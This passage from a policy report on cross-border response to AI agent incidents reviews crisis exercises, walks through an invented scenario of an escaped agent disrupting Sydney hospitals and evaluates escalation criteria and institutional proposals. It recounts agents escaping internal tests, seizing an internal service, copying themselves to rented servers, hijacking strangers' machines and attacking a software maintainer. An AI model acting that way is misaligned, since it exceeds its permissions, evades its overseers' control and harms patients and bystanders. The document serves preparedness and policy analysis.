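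The participants' confusion about what they were facing resembles the Australian government's during the Medicare breach. But FlowGPT was a tool used by criminals, not an agent acting without instructions. Each session also seems to have involved only one country's cabinet, so participants didn't have to wait for a foreign government to respond.

RAND's American exercise did involve rogue agents. Many participants told Smith and colleagues that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario. Participants in another RAND exercise, on AI and biological threats, proposed better early-warning systems, among other capabilities (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

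Other events were mainly for exploring scenarios:

- In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a full-day exercise with people from government, academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and urges governments to start work on the most challenging scenarios at once.
- In January 2025 public safety leaders and federal officials met at an emergency operations centre in Virginia to discuss how AI could delay or shut down emergency services, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025).
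- Participants in a Washington workshop had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes.

Many organisations have untested plans for AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, warns that staff may have forgotten their training or never had any, and that unclear authority wastes critical time. AI companies are making their own plans for the day after a worst case, including plans for a public revolt, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

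### Cyber, health and financial exercises

The best evidence on warnings between countries comes from Cyber Europe, an exercise run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The June 2024 exercise simulated a series of attacks on the energy sector. About 5,000 people took part, including staff from energy companies, regulators, data centres and the EU's technical and operational crisis networks.

ENISA's after-action report found that energy companies reported incidents effectively to authorities in their own countries. Problems arose when an incident at a gas storage site affected two member states. Observers found no clear evidence that authorities who received a report asked about effects abroad. Some response teams named other affected countries, but the observers could not tell how they had worked this out. There was also no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border gas incident, although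 one existed for electricity.

Of the players who gave feedback, 92 per cent said the exercise had significantly improved their readiness, but this measures their confidence rather than how fast they would respond. Experience seems to matter, since 28 per cent of first-time players had felt not very prepared or not prepared at all, compared with 12 per cent of those who had played before. Almost every duty officer in an AI agent incident would be handling one for the first time.

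The next Cyber Europe, in June 2026, simulated attacks that stopped cross-border trains and caused near-collisions at sea. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) calls it the first EU-wide test of the Cyber Blueprint. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. ENISA promised after-action reports in *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), but none seems to be public yet.

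WHO has held two large exercises on sending health experts across borders. The first Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, involved more than 15 countries and a fictional virus, according to the Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). The second, a year later, involved 600 experts from 26 countries and territories and a fictional bacterium, according to a WHO release republished by Fiocruz, a Brazilian health institute. When the second exercise ended, WHO promised a consolidated after-action report but did not publish detailed findings.

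A smaller health drill in December 2025 is closer to what AI warnings would need. Countries tested the communication channels of the International Health Regulations using an imaginary influenza outbreak (WHO, 2025). Nobody could run such a drill for AI today, because governments have not published a list of contact points.

Financial authorities also rehearse across borders. On 17 April 2024, 23 authorities from the G7 countries and some private companies practised responding to a large cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries. The US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024) contains no findings. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), which announces a similar exercise in May 2026, contains none either. But it mentions testing improvements from earlier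 simulations, so the authorities must have found things to improve.

In October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance. Officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### An illustration: Sydney, 2 am on a Saturday

Suppose an AI agent run by an American developer disrupts a network of hospitals in Sydney. It works through two rented accounts, one at a hosting provider in Ireland and one in Singapore. The case is invented, and the timings are estimates that rest on these assumptions:

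- It is mid-December, so 2 am on Saturday in Sydney is still Friday elsewhere: 11 pm in Singapore, 3 pm in Dublin, 10 am in Washington and 7 am in California.
- The agent escaped from an internal test, as in July, and its developer has not noticed.
- Patient records and test results stop loading. Staff see at once that something is wrong, but they suspect ordinary criminals.
- The hospitals have intensive care units, so Australia's critical infrastructure law applies to them. It gives them 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly affects their services.
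- Both providers and the developer read urgent messages within three hours and want to help.
- The developer needs six hours to find the agent once it has a lead.

The six hours are generous, since OpenAI took about a day in July.

### (a) The developer can switch the agent off

In this version the model runs on the developer's own servers, and the agent uses the rented accounts only to relay its traffic.

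| Hour (Sydney time) | Who probably knows | Who must tell whom by law | Who could act at once | Who must ask another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (2 am Saturday) | Night staff at the hospitals | The hospitals must tell the Signals Directorate by hour 12 | The hospitals, by disconnecting systems | Nobody yet |
| 1 (3 am) | The hospitals' technicians and the Signals Directorate | No new duty | Australian network operators, by blocking two addresses | Australia asks the Irish and Singaporean response teams to alert the providers |
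| 4 (6 am) | Both providers; the developer has just received a first message | Probably no new duty | The providers, by closing the accounts | Australia asks the developer to search its records |
| 12 (2 pm) | The developer, which found the agent at hour 10, and ministers in Canberra | The hospitals' report is due; the developer may owe California one by hour 34 | The developer has already stopped the agent | Australia needs Washington only if the developer refuses |
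| 24 (2 am Sunday) | The public | The developer's report is still not due | The hospitals, by restoring their systems | Australia asks Ireland and Singapore to preserve the providers' records |

The law contributes little to this result. The only report due within 24 hours is the hospitals' own, and they would have called for help anyway. California's 24-hour deadline would run from hour 10 to hour 34, and would apply only if the agent has injured somebody. Staff in California might not know whether any patient in Sydney has been harmed. The two-day deadline in the EU's voluntary code, if it applied, would end at hour 58. No law requires any of the four governments to warn another during the first day.

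The incident ends quickly only because the Irish provider happens to see connections between the rented server and the developer's network, so it knows whom to contact. If the agent had hidden its origin behind further relays, Australia might have waited four days to learn whose agent it was, as Hugging Face did after its disclosure in July. At that pace, the developer would recognise its agent early on Wednesday, Sydney time.

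The developer might also hesitate. At hour 10 it is 5 pm on Friday in California, and the test, which involves thousands of other agents, may be worth millions of dollars. If it did, Australia would have to ask Washington for a containment order. The June letter to Anthropic took effect in about seven hours. At that speed, an order signed immediately might take effect by hour 17, but an order of the same kind would not stop a test run by American staff. It also isn't clear which American office would handle the request. The Future Society points out that there is no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

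### (b) The agent runs at the hosting providers

Now suppose the agent has copied its model to powerful rented servers in Ireland and Singapore. Turning off the original in California would not stop the copies. The reporting duties stay the same, because neither server provider's own service has failed, and each provider probably doesn't have to tell its regulator about a customer who attacks somebody else.

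| Hour | Who probably knows | Who could act at once | Who must ask another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Night staff at the hospitals | The hospitals | Nobody yet |
| 1 | The Signals Directorate | The hospitals and Australian network operators | Australia asks Ireland and Singapore for help |
| 4 | Both providers | The Irish provider, which closes its account at 7 pm local time | Australia asks Singapore again, where it is 3 am |
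| 12 | The developer and ministers in Canberra | The Singaporean provider, which closed its account at hour 10 | Australia asks two more countries, where the agent has opened new accounts |
| 24 | Providers in four countries | Each provider, for its own servers | Australia or the developer, in every country where a new account appears |

The table assumes that the night staff in Singapore can read a warning but that only a manager who arrives at 9 am can cut off a paying customer. For six hours after the Irish provider shuts down one copy of the agent, the other therefore still has a working server from which to rent more. Responders could instead ask the Irish provider to wait, so that both accounts close at hour 10. The hospitals are already disconnected, so waiting might do them little further harm, but the agent could spend those six hours attacking someone else.

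Nobody has the authority to choose between these plans. The victim is in Australia, the servers are in Ireland and Singapore, and the company that knows most about the model is in the United States. The Irish provider can simply act first. EU crisis bodies would probably not step in, because nothing in Europe has broken and the event doesn't meet the threshold for a large-scale incident.

The developer can still help in this version by telling providers how large the model is and what hardware it needs. Providers could then search for customers who have recently rented such machines. This might find the new accounts sooner than waiting for an attack to reveal them.

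If a provider refused to close an account, officials would need the legal power to compel it. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets officials order remedial measures in a serious incident, but it defines seriousness mostly by the threat to Singapore and its essential services. Damage to foreign relations also counts, so an attack on Australian hospitals might qualify. It is unclear whether NIS2 would allow such an order in Ireland. Lawyers in both countries would be considering these questions for the first time over a weekend.

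### (c) Nobody has located the copies

In the hardest version, the agent has broken into computers that belong to strangers and works from there.

| Hour | Who probably knows | Who could act at once | Who must ask another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Night staff at the hospitals | The hospitals | Nobody yet |
| 1 | The Signals Directorate, which sees attacks from 40 addresses in nine countries | Australian network operators, by blocking those addresses | Australia sends the list to nine response teams |
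| 4 | Most of the nine response teams | Network operators abroad, for their own customers | Each team that finds new addresses passes them on |
| 12 | Ministers in several capitals, the developer and a few owners | Owners who have read the warning | Governments ask one another whether to block more traffic |
| 24 | The public, though nobody knows how many copies remain | The same owners and operators | Every country, since each depends on the others to clean their machines |

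The response teams can send the list within minutes, but many of the machines are in offices that are empty until Monday. Monday at 9 am is hour 55 in Sydney and hour 66 in Dublin. Even then, judging by Conficker, many owners would probably do nothing. But the agent needs powerful hardware, so most of the 40 machines could be running only a small program that relays instructions. In that case, finding a handful of strong servers would matter more than cleaning all the rest.

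This version most needs a decision from politicians. Blocking whole classes of traffic could protect other hospitals, but it might also cut them off from laboratories and from doctors who read scans at home. At hour 12, ministers would have to weigh these effects without knowing how many copies exist.

If the agent had also seriously disrupted a European power company or bank, the NIS2 duties to report the incident and warn other affected EU members would also apply. Australia would be outside that exchange, even though the same agent was in its hospitals.

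By hour 24 the hospitals would be under pressure to reconnect. No authority has the job of declaring the incident over, so hospital managers would decide whether to reconnect, probably on the advice of the Signals Directorate. That advice could cover only the machines the Directorate knew about.

### Which steps take longest?

| Step | Time needed | What mainly causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the providers and the developer | 3 hours | Staffing |
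| Recognising whose agent it is | 6 hours; about a day at OpenAI's pace in July | Missing information |
| Closing the account in Singapore | 9 hours from the first request | Staffing |
| Compelling a developer that refuses | 7 hours or more after officials decide | Law |
| Compelling a hosting provider that refuses | Unknown | Law |
| Locating the hijacked machines | More than 24 hours | Missing information |
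| Getting owners to clean them | Until Monday at the earliest | Staffing |

Missing information causes the worst delays in (a) and (c). In (a), the missing fact is a name that only the developer can confirm. More staff would help a little by searching the records, but no law could make a company report an escaped agent if it doesn't know about the escape. Requiring developers to keep searchable records would help indirectly.

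Staffing matters most in (b), where the estimates are also least reliable. If Australia's first message, sent at hour 1, went to an inbox like the one at Services Australia and waited 35.5 hours, someone would open it at 2.30 pm on Sunday. The person who answers also has to understand the message. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies.

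The law is slow only when a company refuses to cooperate, which may be rare when hospitals are failing in public. The delay would matter more if a developer could plausibly deny the damage the agent was doing, or if stopping the agent meant switching off a product that millions of people were using. In those cases the seven hours of the June letter are probably a minimum, because they don't include the time officials took to decide.

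The hour of the attack also affects the response. At 2 am in Sydney, the hospitals have fewer staff, but responders have a full working day ahead in California and the end of one in Ireland. If the agent struck at 2 pm on Saturday in Sydney, the hospitals would have more staff, but it would be 3 am in Dublin and 7 pm on Friday in California. The developer's six-hour search would then run from 11 pm to 5 am California time.

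## Which arrangements have been proposed for AI, and does the evidence support them?

In the Sydney example, responders lose most of their time because information is missing and offices are closed, and nobody has the authority to choose between two reasonable plans. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed remedies for all of these problems, but no government is known to have used one in a live AI incident. The best available way to test the proposals is to look at how similar arrangements performed in cyber security, health and finance, and at what the proposals would have changed in 2026.

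### When should one country involve others?

An official who receives the first report of an AI incident has to decide whether the incident concerns other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed guide to that decision. It starts with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws and from the rules for other kinds of emergency, and keeps eight. An official works through the eight in order and stops at the first answer that decides the question.

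| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If clearly not, discard; if unclear, continue while finding out |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue; the framework excludes nothing |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down the system? | Escalate at once if any answer is yes |
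| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | If yes, assess them together |
| 5 | Has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate in the first case; in the second, escalate or alert depending on whether containment needs action abroad and whether the harm is permanent |
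| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a fault that other AI systems may share? | If yes, alert; if no, discard |

Escalating means asking other countries to mobilise. An alert only gives them information or support.

For the seventh criterion, officials estimate D, the share of the situation before the incident that nobody can restore, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). They estimate it in turn for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and repairing the damage to society. If control is gone for good, D is 1 for everything that follows. Officials start with the worst value that fits the early reports, then lower it as facts arrive. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that keeping options open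 has a value of its own when damage may be permanent and better information is on its way. In January 2020, WHO's divided committee instead waited for more information before advising a declaration.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation: a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for espionage, the Grok images, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to plant Russian propaganda in AI training data. Two led to an alert: a platform for AI agents that had left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed, and an agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The team discarded the other three: an alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

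Some of these results seem inconsistent with the criteria. The second criterion excludes nothing, yet the team discarded the military case because it was military. The paper also gives two different explanations for why the Grok case escalated, one based on severity and the other on spread across borders. Duty officers in two capitals who had minutes instead of months to decide would probably disagree more often.

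The sixth criterion has no minimum level of harm, so taken literally it would escalate a fault that caused trivial losses in two countries. The team seems to have applied it less strictly, since the exposed platform presumably had users in several countries but led only to an alert. Without a minimum, contact points could receive so many minor cases that they miss a serious one.

### The criteria applied to the 2026 breaches

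| Date (2026) | Who could apply the criteria | What decides the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July: OpenAI finds that agents control one of its internal services | OpenAI | Staff believe they have regained control, so criterion 8 applies: could a breakout have done severe harm? | Alert or discard |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack | Hugging Face and any government | Criterion 3: nobody can confirm that the unknown developer can stop its agents | Escalate |
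| 12 August: OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach | OpenAI | Criteria 4 and 6: together with the July attack, there is harm in two countries | Escalate |
| 11 September: Services Australia opens the email | Services Australia | Criterion 3, unless OpenAI has confirmed that it controls the agent; otherwise criteria 4 and 6 | Escalate |

The third row makes the biggest difference. Both breaches involved OpenAI agents that went beyond their tasks during internal runs, so it is reasonable to assess them together. OpenAI would then have had to escalate the Medicare case 29 days before it emailed Services Australia.

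The second row depends on how officials treat an unknown developer. The team chose an alert for the agent that attacked the software maintainer, even though nobody had identified the model or the operator behind it. If officials had followed that example on 16 July, the Hugging Face attack would also have led only to an alert. The framework could avoid this by stating that an unidentified developer counts as one that cannot stop its agent.

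Late discovery can also keep incidents from being linked, because the fourth criterion applies only within a set period: 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if people used the systems in similar ways, and 90 if different models behaved alike. The July attack ended 59 days before OpenAI's email and 64 days before Services Australia confirmed the flaw. An official who counted back 60 days would have linked the two breaches on the date of the email, but not on the date of the confirmation.

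Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely determine it early. RAND's exercise, in which guesses about the culprit divided the players, supports that choice. They also left out novelty, which they considered insufficient by itself. That looks like a mistake, because under the health regulations an unusual event must be reported if it meets just one other criterion. That rule would have been easier for Services Australia to apply, because staff would not have needed to know whether OpenAI had its agent under control.

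Better wording cannot remove the limit shown in the 4 July row, where only OpenAI had the facts and had little reason to share them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest mapping who can observe what at each stage of an incident and placing the triggers accordingly. The framework also does not specify which institution should receive an escalated case.

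### RAND's recommendations

Somani and colleagues cover more of the response, from early detection to containment. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, and that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Developers should also prepare fast, flexible containment measures, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

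The events of 2026 most strongly support the advice to rehearse. OpenAI's staff misread the early signs before the July attack, and the NHS had never tested its cyberattack plan locally when WannaCry struck. Mandatory reporting is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because California defines an incident so narrowly that the law probably covers neither of the main breaches.

Tracking computing resources would help most when an agent copies its model to rented servers, because the copies need powerful machines. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

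The evidence so far partly supports the warning about ordinary defences. Hugging Face expelled the agents from its systems with help from its own AI, but OpenAI's 4 July fixes did not keep its agents off the internet beyond 8 July.

RAND's advice on working with other countries is much less specific, saying that developers, safety institutes and government departments should "enhance" coordination. Gruetzemacher also proposes keeping responses proportionate by matching them to three classes of severity. WHO's two levels of emergency, which proved useful for Ebola in 2026, support this approach.

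### Exchanging plans in advance

AI developers publish policies on what they will do before they release a dangerous model. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that these policies neglect what happens when prevention fails, so companies and governments would discuss their responses for the first time during the crisis.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would use. The registry's staff would compare the plans and point out gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed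 to act as promised.

Suppose the two hosting providers in the Sydney example had filed plans. The Irish provider might have promised that if a national response team reports a customer for attacking a hospital, night staff will suspend the account within 30 minutes. The Singaporean provider might have promised the same, but only once a manager arrives at 9 am. Comparing the plans would show that an agent could keep a server at the Singaporean provider for six more hours. That provider could fix this by letting its night staff suspend accounts.

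Financial history supports exchanging plans in advance. Doing so could have alerted authorities in time to the shareholder vote that stood in the way of the Lehman sale. The authorities responsible for Credit Suisse did exchange plans, and they had one ready on the weekend they needed it. But Switzerland chose a different solution, so a filed plan helps other authorities prepare, but they can't be certain that a government will follow it.

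Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much was enough. This is weaker support for a registry, because the players were uncertain about the danger, whereas a registry would mainly reduce uncertainty about what other people will do.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, or mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. Keeping the plans secret is a harder problem, because anyone who obtained them would learn which provider reacts most slowly. Conficker's author watched the people fighting the worm and changed the worm in response. Mengesha would therefore allow the registry to publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans.

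### Contact points and ready-made protocols

The evidence is strongest for contact points reachable at all hours. Health authorities and response teams have relied on them for years, and the Medicare warning went unread for 35.5 hours because there was no such contact point. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* takes the perspective of an affected country. It recommends that Australia adapt the crisis channels of its defence and foreign affairs departments, decide who can authorise what, set up practical lines of communication with the United States and rehearse them in national exercises.

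A contact point for AI would need the authority to send a warning without permission, which many health contact points lacked. Other countries would also need to test it at night, since officials in Beijing left American calls unanswered.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), recommends that governments settle the scope, main duties and wording of treaties and crisis protocols in advance, so that the texts are ready to adopt when needed. The texts should be modular to suit different crises, and should rely on existing means of enforcement where possible. The paper's model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A draft of the amendment, on phasing out certain refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016.

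That example suits their main concern, the rules governments adopt after a crisis. The amendment took effect only in 2019, so a draft treaty would not help authorities respond to an agent that had just escaped.

The proposal for protocols within existing organisations is more promising for a live incident, because an organisation can activate its own protocol without a new treaty. Under it, the Financial Stability Board would extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The central banks' swap lines show how valuable an existing arrangement can be, but those banks had money, legal powers and experienced staff. The UN office could write a protocol, but to use it the office would need staff on duty at night and governments willing to answer them.

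Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend national emergency powers that take effect automatically when agreed conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and restrict a system for a limited time, subject to court review. Automatic powers would save the time officials otherwise spend deciding whether to act. False alarms would also trigger them, so they are best suited to steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an account. A person should still decide whether to switch off a model that hospitals use.

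### A treaty, standing groups or the safety institutes?

AI law lacks a duty to warn other countries, which a treaty could create. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, summarises a TIME article by Jon Truby, who calls for a UN-backed framework. The framework would set out in advance what counts as a warning or a crisis and how to shut a system down, and would route all messages and containment decisions through one official channel.

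Agreed triggers have worked in health. Truby's rule of a single channel would be risky for containment, because the people who fought Conficker and stopped WannaCry did not wait for any central body. The rule would make more sense for public announcements, where conflicting statements from several governments could cause panic.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Just Security agrees with the aim but argues that the world cannot wait for ratification, which it says took a decade for the IAEA. The IAEA actually came into being in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, but that would still be a very long wait in AI.

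A faster option would copy the crisis management groups that regulators set up around large banks. It has no detailed public design for AI, but the home authority of a large developer could meet regularly with the countries that host most of its servers and a few of those that use its models most. They would agree on whom to call, what the developer would hand over and how to shut down a model with the least harm. There are few leading developers, so a handful of groups could cover them.

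Such a group would work best when the developer can still switch the agent off. It would help less if the agent had moved to countries outside the group, and it could not help until someone knew which developer to call. In July, identifying the developer took four days from Hugging Face's announcement. The United States would also have to join, since it is home to most of the leading developers.

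The national AI safety institutes are another candidate. Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network among them instead of a new institution. Wilkinson and colleagues would give the institutes formal roles in a crisis, starting with teams from allied countries, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers.

The national AI institutes' expertise would be valuable, and British government testers reported one of the Claude cases in 2026. But the institutes' international network does not require anyone to be on call, and Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* also argues that officials must decide whether to halt access to a model or warn foreign counterparts, because experts have no special right to choose which burdens society should bear.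 The institutes would therefore make better advisers than leaders, and could tell a minister within an hour whether a shutdown was likely to work.

### Who should lead?

| Candidate | Speed | Information | Legal power | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home authority | Hours, once it knows: the June order to Anthropic took about seven | Good if the developer reports, otherwise poor | Strong over the developer, weak over servers abroad | Other countries may suspect it of protecting its own company |
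| Worst-affected country | Can start at once | Good on the damage, poor on the agent | Its own networks and companies | Good among victims, weaker with the home country |
| International body | Days, judging by WHO and the EU | Depends on its members | None without a new treaty | Potentially the widest, if rivals accept it |
| Developer under supervision | Minutes to a day, once it knows | Best on its own agent | Only its own systems and customer contracts | Lowest, because it may be liable |

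The home authority has the strongest claim when the developer can still stop the agent. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would build on this by requiring AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident so that the agency could coordinate containment. The agency could later demand information for its investigation and order all relevant providers to improve their security. Twenty-four hours is too long for a live incident, and the American government is not ready for the role. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the White House's AI plan left gaps in coverage and did not settle who has authority to carry it out.

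An affected country has the strongest reason to act quickly. But officials may not know for days which country is worst affected, and this can change as the agent moves. Australia might lead on Saturday and find on Sunday that hospitals in Canada were in greater danger.

An international body could be fairer to countries without their own AI industry, but it would have to rely on others to carry out every decision. WHO and the EU's crisis networks have the same problem, even though their members recognise their role.

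Developers have moved fastest when they understood the problem. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes without help from any government. OpenAI took containment measures within a day of noticing suspicious activity on its network in July, but it had restarted the tests three days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. A supervisor would therefore need the power to keep a test switched off and would have to be on the call when the company decided whether to resume it.

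None of the four can lead throughout an incident, so a better rule would let the lead change hands. In sea rescue, the first coordination centre to receive a distress call stays responsible until another accepts the case. Under a similar rule for AI, the first affected authority to recognise an incident would coordinate the response until the home authority agreed to take over. If the agent had copied itself to servers in several countries, a handover would help little, because the home authority could not order those servers shut down either. The first authority might as well keep coordinating, with each country giving orders on its own territory.

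This rule would have given Australia or the United States a clear starting point in 2026, but the rule depends on the home authority accepting the handover. If the home authority refused, the affected country would still have no power over the developer.

### Three reasons for doubt

Sceptics can argue that existing cyber channels are good enough. Gomez and colleagues reply that those channels catch AI incidents only when they disrupt computer systems or infrastructure, and miss problems such as pricing programs that learn to collude. That argument supports AI rules in general but is weak here, since an agent that breaks into computers is a normal case for a response team. The sceptics are largely right about containment. Their case is weaker beyond it, because response teams cannot search a developer's logs, and Australia's cyber procedures were not designed to recognise a novel incident.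 Both gaps call for additions to the cyber system, which would be cheaper and faster than building a separate one.

A second doubt is whether governments will agree on anything before a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may be possible only after one, and the response to Chernobyl supports this view. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later. But Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that crises with a disputed origin and an obvious country to blame, such as COVID-19, tend to produce little cooperation. If an American AI agent damaged hospitals abroad, the incident could easily become that kind of crisis.

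The 2026 breaches were a small test of this theory. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, American developers had signed an accord, the United States and China had agreed to create a warning channel, and Australia had accepted plans for a reporting duty. It is unclear how much the breaches contributed to the first two. None of the three yet gives a government a working way to get a foreign AI agent stopped. Mengesha argues against waiting because countries can still choose how much of a burden to take on in preparing, whereas a crisis would impose one on them.

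Rivals may also refuse to share what they know. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that China will not let outsiders examine its models' weights and that the United States has little incentive to limit its own industry by treaty. They wrote in March that competition between the two countries had stalled talks on global AI governance. Six months later the two governments agreed on the warning channel, perhaps because a warning requires neither access to weights nor limits on development. Some Chinese experts had wanted more for years. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined an international group that called for AI emergency preparedness institutions in September 2024.

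Mengesha suggests that countries that trust each other, such as the United States and Britain, could begin with compatible procedures without waiting for rivals, and let others join later. FIRST grew roughly this way, from a few teams to hundreds, although suspending its Russian members left a gap. Ireland, Singapore and Australia could still remove most of the delay in the Sydney example without Russia or China, provided the American developer answered their calls.
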